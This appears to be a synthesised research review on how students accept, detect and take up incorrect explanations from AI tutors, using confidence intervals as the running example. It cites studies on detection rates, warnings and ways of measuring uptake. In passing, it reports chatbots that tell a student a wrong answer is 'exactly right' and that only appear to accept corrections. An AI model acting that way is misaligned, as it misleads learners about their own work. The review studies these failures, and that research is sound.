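# Do students who accept incorrect AI explanations learn the wrong concept? How the uptake of tutor errors is measured

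## Accepting an explanation and learning a concept

AI tutors are chat programs that use large language models to explain school and university subjects, answer questions and mark students' work. Some of their explanations are wrong, and students often do not object. A student who does not object may keep using the wrong idea after the chat, or may not retain it at all.

Suppose a student in an introductory statistics course asks an AI tutor what a 95% confidence interval is, and the tutor replies that it is the range containing 95% of the data. The reply is fluent and includes a small worked example, but it is false. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values, computed from a sample, for an unknown quantity in a population, usually its mean. The 95% describes the procedure, not any single interval, which either contains the true mean or does not. *Students' Conceptual Metaphors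 Influence Their Statistical Reasoning About Confidence Intervals* (Grant and Nathan, 2008) explains that if researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, 95% of those intervals would contain the true mean.

The two readings diverge quickly as the sample grows. For a sample of size n from a population with standard deviation σ, the interval extends 1.96σ/√n either side of the sample mean, so it narrows as n grows, while the spread of the data stays the same. If the data are normally distributed, the share of them inside the interval is roughly 2Φ(1.96/√n) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This share is about 30% for a sample of 25, 16% for 100 and 1.6% for 10,000. Axelrod and Kaplan (2019), who use commuting times as their example, warn that many students and professionals make this mistake.

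Several things may happen after the tutor's reply:

- The student notices that it is wrong, and may or may not mention it.
- She skims it and it makes no impression.
- She copies it into one homework answer and thinks no more about it.
- She remembers it the next day and could repeat it, but has forgotten it by the exam.
- She applies it for months, to opinion polls, drug trials and other problems that look nothing like the original one.

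A chat log that ends with her typing "ok, thanks" is compatible with all of these.

### Acceptance, detection, uptake and misconception

A wrong explanation is any tutor message that contains a false claim, step or reason, even if its final answer is right. A student accepts it by treating it as correct when it arrives, whether by agreeing with it, copying it or not objecting. Many studies report acceptance because researchers can measure it directly from the log.

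Detection means recognising that the explanation is wrong. A student can detect an error and still let it pass, in which case the log will record an acceptance. Researchers therefore have to measure detection by asking students, for instance by having them judge a mixture of correct and incorrect explanations. They also cannot assume it from a person's training. In a letter that appears in the blog post *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals*, Rink Hoekstra reports that researchers understood confidence intervals hardly better than students who had not yet taken a course in inferential statistics.

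Uptake means using the tutor's wrong idea in one's own later answers, without the tutor present. Measuring it requires an unaided test with at least one question on which the error leads to a particular wrong answer, called the target wrong answer. For example, a tutor might wrongly teach that a 95% confidence interval for a mean contains 95% of the individual values. Students could then be told that the 95% interval for the mean commute, from a sample of 10,000 people, runs from 29.7 to 30.3 minutes, and be asked roughly what share of those people have a commute in that range. A student who believes the tutor will answer 95%. A student who answers 50% is also wrong, but did not get that answer from the tutor.

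In this report, a misconception is a wrong idea that a person applies consistently across different problems, rather than a slip or a guess. Most education researchers use the term more loosely, according to the essay *Misconceptions Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow*, to mean a scientifically incorrect idea that is persistent and common. Showing that a student has a misconception requires several transfer questions, which look different from what the tutor taught but need the same concept, and preferably a delayed test days or weeks later.

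To measure whether students picked up a tutor's mistake, we need to know how they would have answered without the tutor. delMas, Garfield and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing Students' Conceptual Understanding After a First Course in Statistics*, gave a 40-question test to 763 students at 20 US colleges and universities, at the start and end of an ordinary course. At the start, 48.4% correctly rejected the claim that 95% of the sample data lie in the interval. At the end 43.2% did, a drop small enough to be chance. More than half the students would therefore have agreed with the tutor's mistake without being taught it by the tutor. Correct rejections of a closely related claim, that the interval holds 95% of the *population's* data, rose from 32.6% to 67.6%. The choice between "sample" and "population" in a test question can therefore change the apparent result.

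Question format may matter as much. Crooks, Bartel and Alibali (2019), in *Conceptual Knowledge of Confidence Intervals in Psychology Undergraduate and Graduate Students*, call the belief that an interval gives the range of individual scores the "individual scores misconception". Only 3 of their 40 students expressed it in open answers, and statements of it received an average accuracy rating of 1.56 out of 5. Their students had high test scores and nearly half were in graduate school, so question format cannot explain all of the gap. Still, researchers will probably find the error less often when they ask open questions than when they offer it as an answer option.

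### What a wrong explanation has to fit into

Researchers on learning do not agree on what a concept is. In *What changes in conceptual change?*, diSessa and Sherin (1998) complain that much of the earlier literature never made its account explicit. Crooks and colleagues offer a workable definition of conceptual knowledge as an understanding of general principles and relationships. With confidence intervals, that includes knowing why a larger sample gives a narrower interval. Asking students how sample size affects the interval can therefore help show how fully they have absorbed the tutor's error. The range holding 95% of commute times does not narrow as the sample grows, so a student who has built the error into her understanding should expect the interval to keep its width, whereas one who has only memorised the tutor's sentence may still say, correctly, that it narrows.

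Students also interpret an explanation through the picture they already have. Grant and Nathan interviewed three graduate students, studied their speech and hand gestures, and described two competing pictures of a confidence interval. In the correct one, the interval is a ring of changing size thrown at a fixed stake, the true mean. In the other, the interval is a fixed dartboard and the true mean is a dart that lands in a different place each time. Three volunteers are too few to show how common either picture is, but a student who imagines a dartboard could easily accept the tutor's sentence by treating the darts as data points. In interviews for *Confidence Means What?!?*, Kaplan and Roland found that students also apply the everyday meaning of "confidence", being sure of something, when they interpret the interval.

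Younger children's prior ideas can strongly affect what they take from a text. In *Conceptual Change from the Framework Theory Side of the Fence* (Vosniadou and Skopeliti, 2013), 79 third and fifth graders near Athens explained day and night, read one of two short texts, recalled it, and explained day and night again. One text gave the intuitive but wrong explanation that the sun goes behind the mountains, and the other gave the correct scientific explanation that the Earth turns. Children recalled the intuitive text more fully and with fewer errors, and even those who already knew the correct explanation found the intuitive text easy to recall. All but one of the children who started with an intuitive explanation and read the scientific text distorted it. Peter, a third grader, ended up saying that the Earth turns while the sun travels to another country. Ethan recalled the scientific text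 fairly well but then repeated his old explanation word for word. Recalling an explanation is therefore weak evidence that a child has adopted it, presumably whether the explanation is right or wrong.

Vosniadou and Skopeliti take such results as support for the view that misconceptions belong to coherent systems. In this view, children build a loose but connected theory of the physical world from experience and fit new information into it. Others share this general outlook. *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories* (Özdemir and Clark, 2007) summarises the classic 1982 account by Posner and colleagues, in which learners exchange one conception for another when they are dissatisfied with the old one and find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful. *Three types of conceptual change* (Chi, 2008) separates conflicts by size into single false beliefs, flawed mental models, and concepts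 placed in the wrong basic category, as when students think of heat as a substance. For a false belief, Chi (2013) pairs revision with refutation, which suggests that a plain correction may be enough.

Andrea diSessa holds that untaught knowledge consists of many small pieces, which particular situations bring to mind. An example is "closer means stronger", which works for lamps and loudspeakers but misleads people who use it to explain why summer is hot.

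The two camps have tested their accounts against each other using the meaning of the word "force". Ioannides and Vosniadou interviewed 105 children and could assign almost 90% of them to one of seven consistent meanings. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, put very similar questions to 30 children and teenagers. Only 5 fitted any of those meanings fully, all in a vaguely specified category about gravity. The preschoolers were hard to interview and younger than those in the original study. But even without them, and allowing two mismatches in ten, only 10 of the other 21 participants fitted a meaning, too few to support the coherent view. Özdemir and Clark favour the pieces account, partly because of their own replication in Turkey. *Misconceptions Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow* concludes that both accounts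 have value, since some wrong ideas look like theories and others like fragments.

Neither camp wrote about AI tutors, but each account implies something about how a single wrong explanation affects a student. If knowledge is coherent, a student should easily adopt an error that fits what they already believe, and then repeat it across many kinds of problem. An error that clashes with those beliefs should appear in the student's answers in distorted form or not at all, and one message should rarely overturn a whole system of beliefs. If knowledge is in pieces, the student should add the error as one more piece, use it on questions that resemble the tutored one but not on others, and hold it alongside the correct definition without sensing a contradiction.

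The statistics data look more like the second prediction. By the end of the course, 74.3% of students in the study by delMas and colleagues recognised a valid interpretation of a confidence interval, and many of them also accepted an invalid one. This comparison calls for caution because both accounts grew mainly out of ideas that children form from everyday life, such as ideas about the sky or about pushing and pulling. Nobody grows up with intuitions about confidence intervals, so a beginner may have no rival idea to defend. In Posner's terms, "the range containing 95% of the data" is intelligible and plausible, and it appears useful, arguably more useful than the correct account, which involves imaginary repeated samples.

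### Three kinds of tutor error

The simplest error is a wrong answer with a wrong reason. For example, the tutor answers the commuting question with 95%, "because the interval contains 95% of the data". The student has a fair chance of discovering the error from an answer key or a classmate who got a different number. If she doesn't, her choice of the target wrong answer on a test will reveal it.

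Those warning signs are absent when the tutor gives a right answer with a wrong reason. Suppose the student asks whether a 99% confidence interval is wider than a 95% one, and the tutor replies that it is, because it has to hold more of the data. The answer matches the key, so she can keep getting such questions right for the wrong reason, and an ordinary exam score will not show it. To detect the error, researchers need a question on which the true reason and the false one lead to different answers.

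The tutor can also confirm a mistake that the student already held. *EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of classroom chatbots, calls this a "missed error" and gives the example of a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54 and is told "Exactly right". *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students, reports a real case. One student wrote that a piece of code discarded everything except strings, when it actually discarded the strings, and the AI tutor accepted the answer as conceptually correct. The student realised the mistake only after seeing the model answers, and blamed the tutor's error on AI having a poor memory. Without the model answers, a comparison of the student's beliefs before and after would have found no change. The harm is a missed correction, and perhaps extra confidence, so the right comparison group is students whose tutor did correct the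 mistake.

How often each kind occurs depends on the tutor and the task. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4, now a very old model, gave on a statistics mock exam in Munich in January 2024. They found errors in 167 (7%), including 30 in feedback on correct answers. In 30 messages about one regression question, the model treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household has children, as the number of children. In 14 others, it showed the right formula for a chi-squared statistic but explained a different method of calculating it.

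### From acceptance to learning

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students should easily notice from convincing wrong explanations, which they say "silently" introduce incorrect concepts into students' minds. They may well be right, but their data consist of exam answers, the feedback and two surveys, with no later statistics question to show what students learned from the faulty messages. In the final survey, 93% of respondents who had used the platform rated its feedback as useful, which is evidence about trust rather than learning.

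Other papers also move from a faulty message to a mislearned concept. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ceci n'est pas une explication* that flawed feedback in language-learning software may reinforce misconceptions, but they base this on a benchmark that grades AI systems and involves no learners. *SafeTutors* (2026) comes closer, since its scoring instructions cover whether a student's misconception shrinks, persists or grows over a tutoring conversation. But the tutor is present throughout that conversation. A student who repeats the tutor's false sentence a few turns later has accepted it, but may not use it a week later.

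Planting errors helps because researchers then know what each error was and who saw it. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a system that did this while students tested chatbots they had designed, rewriting some replies to be materially wrong but still fluent. Its purpose was to study how students notice and respond to the errors, which covers detection and acceptance. As it stands, the system would be a poor test of uptake because it altered replies only when a student's chatbot settings scored badly, so the students who saw the most errors had also written the weakest instructions.

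Research on successful tutoring already separates success with a tutor's help from success alone, a distinction missing from work on tutor errors. In a trial in UK classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), students who chatted with Google's LearnLM under expert supervision resolved their misconception 95.4% of the time, against 86.8% for students who got a pre-written hint. The researchers called this guided success and also tested whether the same students could solve a new problem without help. Students who accept a tutor's error need the same second test before we can conclude that they learned the wrong concept.

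## Whether students notice a wrong explanation

Researchers can't directly observe whether a student believes an explanation, so they record something she does: judging the explanation right or wrong, pressing a report button, changing an answer or rating her confidence. The results depend heavily on which measure they choose. Across the experiments described here, students let through between 8% and about 80% of wrong explanations.

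### Ways of recording acceptance

The most direct method is to show students an explanation and ask whether it is correct. Every student has to answer, so researchers do not have to interpret silence, and they can include correct explanations to identify students who reject everything. But the question prompts students to check each step more carefully than they would when reading to learn a method for their homework. Judgement tasks therefore probably show close to the best that students can do. They also do not record why a student rejects an explanation, and she may reject a wrong one because she believes something else that is equally wrong.

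A report button is closer to ordinary study because students don't have to press it. But reporting an error interrupts their work and gains them little, so a low count can include both errors they missed and errors they noticed but ignored. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) has this problem, with a reporting rate of roughly 15% for errors planted in a chatbot. Students may also see little point in objecting in the chat. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a survey study, describes chatbots that respond to students' corrections by repeating the error, or by apologising and only appearing to accept the correction.

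Researchers can avoid relying on students to speak up by having them answer a question, showing them the AI's view and letting them revise. In Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. They switched about 15% of the time. Studies of advice-taking usually express this as the "weight of advice":

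weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. With only two diagnoses to choose from, every answer scores 0 or 1, so the average weight, 0.15, is the share of answers that changed. A student who became much less sure but kept her diagnosis scores 0. The method also misses anyone who held the AI's view from the start. Each case in this study fitted both diagnoses by design, so switching was not a mistake, and the 15% measures willingness to take advice rather than failure to notice an error.

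Counting only changed answers can miss changes in confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then read them again with an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, so in at least 9.5% of readings their confidence changed without a change in classification. Some of the changes in confidence may have come from reading the mammograms a second time, since no group did a second reading without AI.

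Confidence ratings pick up these smaller shifts, but researchers can learn about errors from them only by also checking whether the answer was right. Asking students how much the AI influenced them has a similar limit. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students improved and those of 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Apparently, they could tell that the AI had influenced them but not whether it had made their rankings more accurate.

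General surveys are even weaker evidence of whether students detect errors. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* describes a King's College London survey in which 85% of students who use AI said they had found problems in its output, while fewer than half of students said they regularly check it. Students can report only the errors they noticed, so the 85% figure doesn't show whether they catch most errors or have caught only one.

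### Engineering students judging four solutions

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, ran a judgement task at Duke University using errors that a model had made. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, on 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a standard multiple-choice test of basic mechanics, and 26 from a similar test on electricity and magnetism. They submitted each question as a screenshot 100 separate times. The model was right 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. On two mechanics questions it picked the same wrong option all 100 times, so a student who asked again to check would have got the same wrong answer.

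For the student survey, Deutsch and Oca chose two correct solutions and two wrong ones, each with an answer and a short rationale. They recruited 38 engineering students through flyers and mailing lists, asked them not to use AI, and had them judge whether each solution was correct.

| Solution shown | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
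| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, correct | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted 6 of the 76 wrong solutions they saw (7.9%) and rejected 16 of the 76 correct ones (21.1%), so they judged wrong solutions more accurately than correct ones. Deutsch and Oca say this in their discussion section but state the reverse in their results. Their conclusion that engineering students "do not reliably detect" wrong solutions seems harsh for a group that rejected 92% of them, though students were highly confident in several of the six mistaken acceptances.

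Rejecting 92% of wrong solutions means little without the other number, since a student who rejected everything would score 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general readiness to say "wrong". It assumes that every explanation gives the reader some impression of wrongness. Wrong explanations give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap, and the reader rejects anything above a personal threshold. Here a hit is a wrong solution that a student rejects and a false alarm is a correct solution that she rejects. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, then

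d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The quantity d′ is the distance between the two curves, and is 0 for someone who cannot tell them apart. The threshold c is 0 for someone with no leaning, and negative for someone inclined to reject.

The Duke hit rate was 70/76, or 0.921 (z = 1.41), and the false-alarm rate was 16/76, or 0.211 (z = −0.80). This gives a d′ of about 2.2, which means the students could tell the solutions apart well, and a c of about −0.3, which means they leaned towards rejecting them.

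These values are only illustrative because they pool 38 people, who surely differed in ability and suspicion, and rest on four items. Twelve of the 16 false alarms came from a single question, which may just have involved difficult physics. d′ is about 2.9 for the mechanics pair and 1.7 for the other pair when calculated separately.

The same arithmetic shows how much the setting could matter. Students in the Duke study had reason to be suspicious, because half of the solutions were wrong and the survey had asked how well they thought they could detect AI hallucinations. A student with the same d′ of 2.2 might instead have a tutor that is wrong 7% of the time, the rate that Herklotz and colleagues found in GPT-4's feedback on statistics answers. Correct explanations would then outnumber wrong ones by about 13 to 1. To minimise misjudgements, she would reject an explanation only when her impression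 of it was at least 13 times as likely to come from a wrong explanation as from a correct one. That puts her threshold at ln(13.3)/2.2, or about 1.2. She would then reject only 1% of correct explanations but accept 52% of wrong ones.

She would be no worse at physics than the students in the survey, and her overall accuracy would be excellent. The calculation gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, so a student who thinks learning something false is worse than making a needless check should be more suspicious than this. Students who rarely accept wrong explanations in a judgement task may still accept them often during ordinary study.

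Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often scored lower (ρ = −0.364, p = 0.025), and describe this as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations. But the score is the total number of correct judgements out of four, and 16 of the 22 misjudgements were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may have accepted more wrong solutions or rejected more correct ones, and the correlation doesn't show which. Students accepted a wrong solution only six times in the whole sample, which is too few to analyse gullibility separately. Students' confidence in their own ability to detect hallucinations had a similar negative correlation with the score, but it was not significant (ρ = −0.301, p = 0.066).

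The paper warns that students who accept faulty reasoning may learn incorrect concepts, but it did not test this. The survey ended with questions about strategies and trust, and no student had to solve a new problem afterwards.

### Economics students with a grade at stake

Suspicion and motivation do not guarantee detection. Dang and Nguyen, in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, studied 211 second-year economics and management students at a UK business school whose coursework included an answer written by ChatGPT-3.5. According to the authors' article for Innovation News Network, *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, the question was worth 15% of the assessment grade, and the instructions told students to evaluate the econometrics and ignore the style. They had time, course materials and a good reason to look. Only 20% identified the error. (One sentence in Dang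 and Nguyen's workshop paper, *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, has 20% *failing* to detect it, but elsewhere the same paper gives 20% as the success rate.)

About 80% of the business students missed the error, while only 8% of judgements missed one at Duke, partly because the tasks differed. A Duke student who noticed nothing could still guess and be right half the time. She could also work out the multiple-choice question herself and compare answers. The business students had to find what was wrong in a piece of prose and explain it. The subject matter was also different. The physics came from tests of introductory concepts, and the econometrics came from a course that the students were five weeks into.

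Dang and Nguyen found that strong academic performance, interpretive skill, writing ability and scepticism about AI predicted detection, while the ability to apply knowledge by rote was less useful. If markers judged detection from a written critique, however, a student who saw the problem but described it badly could have been counted as missing it, and good writers would have had an advantage even if they noticed no more than others.

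After the coursework, the students received solutions and feedback about the error. Those who had missed it did no worse in the final exam than those who had found it. Dang and Nguyen attribute this to the feedback, which is plausible, but no group went without it for comparison. An overall exam mark also cannot show whether any students still held the mistaken idea from the ChatGPT answer.

### Medical students answering with the explanation in view

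In a real tutoring session, a student is usually trying to answer something else when the wrong explanation arrives. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested what happens then. They randomly divided 111 medical students, who had finished their foundational courses but not started their main clinical rotations, into three groups of 37. All of them answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, another saw correct AI-generated ones, and the remaining group saw misleading ones, which often began with accurate premises and led to a false conclusion. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, reports these results:

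| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Mean confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation's option | 25% | 30% | 70% |

The bottom row is the most useful because it separates students who followed the explanation from those who were wrong for other reasons. Multiplying it by the share of answers that were wrong gives the share of all answers that matched the target wrong answer, which was about 64% with misleading explanations and 20% with none. The fall in accuracy alone, from 21% to 9%, badly understates how often students went along with the AI, because most of those who followed it would have been wrong anyway.

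The students without explanations seem to have been close to guessing. If each question had five options, guessing would produce the right answer 20% of the time, and any given wrong option would make up 25% of the wrong answers. The actual figures were 21% and 25%. So the trial shows how students respond to a confident explanation when they know almost nothing about the question. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would notice an error in a topic they half understand.

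Misleading explanations drew students to the option they favoured about 64% of the time, yet correct ones raised accuracy by only two points. If students simply follow fluent text, correct explanations should have helped them a great deal. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed to an option less plainly than the misleading ones. In an editorial in the same journal, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) relate the result to evidence that ready-made answers lead to shallower knowledge. Shallower knowledge might explain a poor score on a later test, but these students answered with the explanation on the screen.

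Correct and misleading explanations each raised students' confidence by about half a point. With correct explanations, students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. With misleading explanations this difference disappeared, so students could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to check again.

Persuasiveness also varied a lot by question. When the misleading explanations were highly persuasive, 82% of students who saw them chose the target wrong answer, compared with 18% of the group without explanations. When they were less persuasive, the figures were 42% and 23%. A study that plants only two or three errors could therefore get very different acceptance rates depending on which errors it uses. Teng and colleagues note that their explanations were either entirely right or entirely wrong, which may exaggerate the effect of the more mixed output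 that students normally see.

The students answered no related questions later without the explanations, so the 64% measures acceptance only.

### Why fluent explanations persuade and knowledge protects

A wrong prediction can mislead people even without an explanation, so the effect of the wording needs separate evidence. The best evidence comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In this study, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI's prediction was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the important regions, a set of similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI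 model that could read images.

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong. A bare prediction raised it by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. Most of the loss therefore came from the wrong prediction itself, and the written explanation added about 5 points to it after statistical adjustment (p = 0.035).

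Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it interprets the image for the viewer. A heat map leaves the viewer to work out why a region matters, whereas a paragraph links visible features to a conclusion and feels complete. Text may also change what the viewer sees, so that an ambiguous border starts to look irregular once the text mentions an irregular border. GPT-4V rarely invented features. Its explanation for one harmless but unusual mole cited the mole's mismatched halves, a real warning sign of melanoma. A participant who checked the photograph might well have agreed that the halves did not match, and so become more convinced of the wrong answer.

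In the same study, three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI's prediction was right, participants trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the difference was clearest for explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly. This suggests that participants were responding to something other than the quality of the reasoning. It may have been fluency, but text differs from a heat map in many other ways. A better test of fluency would give students the same false claim in polished and clumsy wording.

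Fluent text alone does not always persuade students. The medical students in the experiment by Kıyak and colleagues read explanations for the opposite diagnosis and kept their own about 85% of the time. They were further along in their training than those in Teng's trial, and they had already committed to an answer, unlike a student who asks a tutor to explain something new. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of order by showing some participants the AI's suggestion first and asking others for their own diagnosis first. Seeing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of highly deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this was not significant after adjustment.

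Knowledge helps because readers can notice an error only if it conflicts with something they already know or can see. Herklotz and colleagues found GPT-4 errors that were very easy to notice and others that were very hard. In feedback on a table about cat and dog ownership, the model brought in birds and fish, which a student can notice from the table without knowing any statistics. In six other messages, it discussed two correlation coefficients, Pearson's and Spearman's, without mentioning that Spearman's suits ordinal data such as rankings. Only someone who already knew this would notice the omission, and the feedback was supposed to teach it. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* similarly distinguishes invented references, which any student can look up, from flawed reasoning, which takes expertise to spot.

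A student's existing beliefs help her notice a wrong explanation only if those beliefs are correct. Many of the beginners delMas and colleagues tested already made the confidence-interval error, so they would not have recognized it as wrong if a tutor had repeated it.

The usual evidence that expertise protects people from AI errors is weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph, and wrong AI predictions hardly affected their accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the study, calls expertise a firewall. But the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen by the 21 points that laypeople lost, which makes the comparison unfair.

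A better comparison uses 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The share who were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as being right only on cases where the AI was right, was about 7 percentage points higher among the students after adjustment (p = 0.037). But this measure only shows agreement with the AI's mistakes when there are two choices, such as melanoma and mole. When people can name any disease, someone can ignore the AI, give a different wrong diagnosis and still count as deferential, and less knowledgeable people will do that more often. Counting matches with the AI's particular wrong answer, as Teng and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

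Even so, Orson Xu, who led the study, gave Columbia DBMI a persuasive explanation. He said experts can compare an AI's explanation with what they know, whereas for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". Students learning a new topic are less experienced users almost by definition. Workload and incentives probably contribute too. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists overtrust, cognitive overload and a focus on short-term gains as reasons why learners miss chatbot errors.

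### Whether warnings help

The easiest response is to tell students that the AI can be wrong, as ChatGPT's standard notice does. Kıyak and colleagues showed a prominent version of that notice to half of the medical students in their study. It made no visible difference, as students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. The estimate is imprecise, and the warning could have cut the odds of switching by about half or raised them to about two and a half times as high (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). The students were also already sceptical, which left little room for a reduction. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

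Two months after the coursework, Dang and Nguyen told a random half of their students how few of the class had found ChatGPT's error, and then surveyed everyone. Only 43 replied. They write in their workshop paper that the informed students were less confident about detecting errors and more worried about them, but their table shows the opposite, with confidence of 3.35 out of 4 in the informed group and 1.69 in the other. The columns may have been switched. Either way, the survey asked about attitudes and did not test whether anyone had become better at finding errors.

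In a classroom experiment in Tokyo, *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) analysed behavioural data from 252 seventh graders who practised systems of linear equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox. One group read that Maddox can make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance, while the other read only that they should pay careful attention to his messages. Since both groups saw a message, the difference between them comes from the mention of mistakes and critical thinking rather than from the pop-up.

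The warned pupils asked for more hints than the other group (1.09 against 0.75 per problem-solving step, p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made pupils more reflective, or more aware of their own uncertainty. But the extra hints came from Maddox, the source the pupils had just learned to doubt. They could have asked for another hint to check the previous one or to get the answer with less work, and the hint counts would look the same in both cases.

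The experiment could not have measured whether pupils notice wrong explanations, because Maddox's hints were pre-written and correct, and the researchers planted no errors. They tested pupils before and after the practice, but class cancellations kept many from taking the second test, and the paper does not report the scores.

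## How a learned wrong concept is told apart from a low score

Suppose researchers plant an error in an AI tutor's explanations, test the students the next day without the tutor, and find that they score lower than students who received correct explanations. They may have learned the error, but the lower score could have other causes. The tutor may have contradicted the textbook and left them confused. They may have spent ten minutes on a step that made no sense, and so practised less. They may have learned nothing and guessed. Ordinary scoring does not distinguish these cases because it treats all wrong answers equally, as *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* (2019) points out.

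### Counting the target wrong answer

The direct measure of uptake is a subtraction:

uptake = share choosing the target wrong answer after seeing the error − share choosing it in the comparison group

Here is an invented example, with one test question and two different outcomes for the exposed students:

| | Correct | Target wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 60% | 15% | 25% |
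| Exposed group A | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Exposed group B | 45% | 15% | 40% |

Both exposed groups scored 15 points below the comparison group, but only group A took up the error, choosing the target wrong answer 20 points more often. That rise exceeded the 15-point loss of correct answers because some students who would have made a different mistake made the tutor's instead. Group B chose the target wrong answer no more often than the comparison group did, and its extra mistakes were spread over the other options. Something in the tutoring harmed group B, but there is no evidence here that these students learned the tutor's error.

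The result for group B is a net figure, so some students may still have adopted the error. For example, five students in a hundred might have adopted it while five others, who already believed it, became suspicious and dropped it.

Guessing can also produce a small rise in the target wrong answer. If a question has five options and the planted error confuses 25 in every 100 students so badly that they pick at random instead of answering correctly, five of them will choose each option. The share of correct answers falls by 20 points and the target wrong answer gains 5, although nobody believed the tutor. The other three wrong options also gain 5 points each, so researchers can detect guessing by checking them. In group A the other wrong answers became rarer, which makes guessing a poor explanation.

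An estimate from one question and a modest sample is rough. The 95% confidence interval for group A's 20 points runs from about 8 to 32 with 100 students in each group, and from about 1 to 39 with 37 in each group.

The subtraction measures uptake only if students answer without the tutor, and lasting uptake only if they also answer after a delay. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, students could see the explanation while they answered, so the 44-point difference measures acceptance rather than uptake.

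### When nobody knows which wrong answer to count

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot has misled a class may not know which wrong answer to look for. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, propose a measure for roughly this situation, in which a class has done badly on a question and the teacher wants to know whether the students share a mistake or are guessing. If pᵢ is the share of the wrong answers that went to wrong option i, then

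D′ = 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

D′ is the effective number of wrong options in use. On a question with four wrong options, it is 1 if all the students who answered wrong chose the same option and 4 if they split evenly among the four. If ten of thirteen wrong answers went to one option and one to each of the others, D′ is about 2.2.

Diener and colleagues tried this on two cohorts of physics students in Botswana, 48 in one year and 206 in the next. The students took the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, a 47-question multiple-choice test. The researchers picked out seven questions that few students answered correctly and where the wrong answers clustered heavily on the same choices. On average, about 80% of the wrong answers to those questions matched a misconception that other researchers had already documented through interviews.

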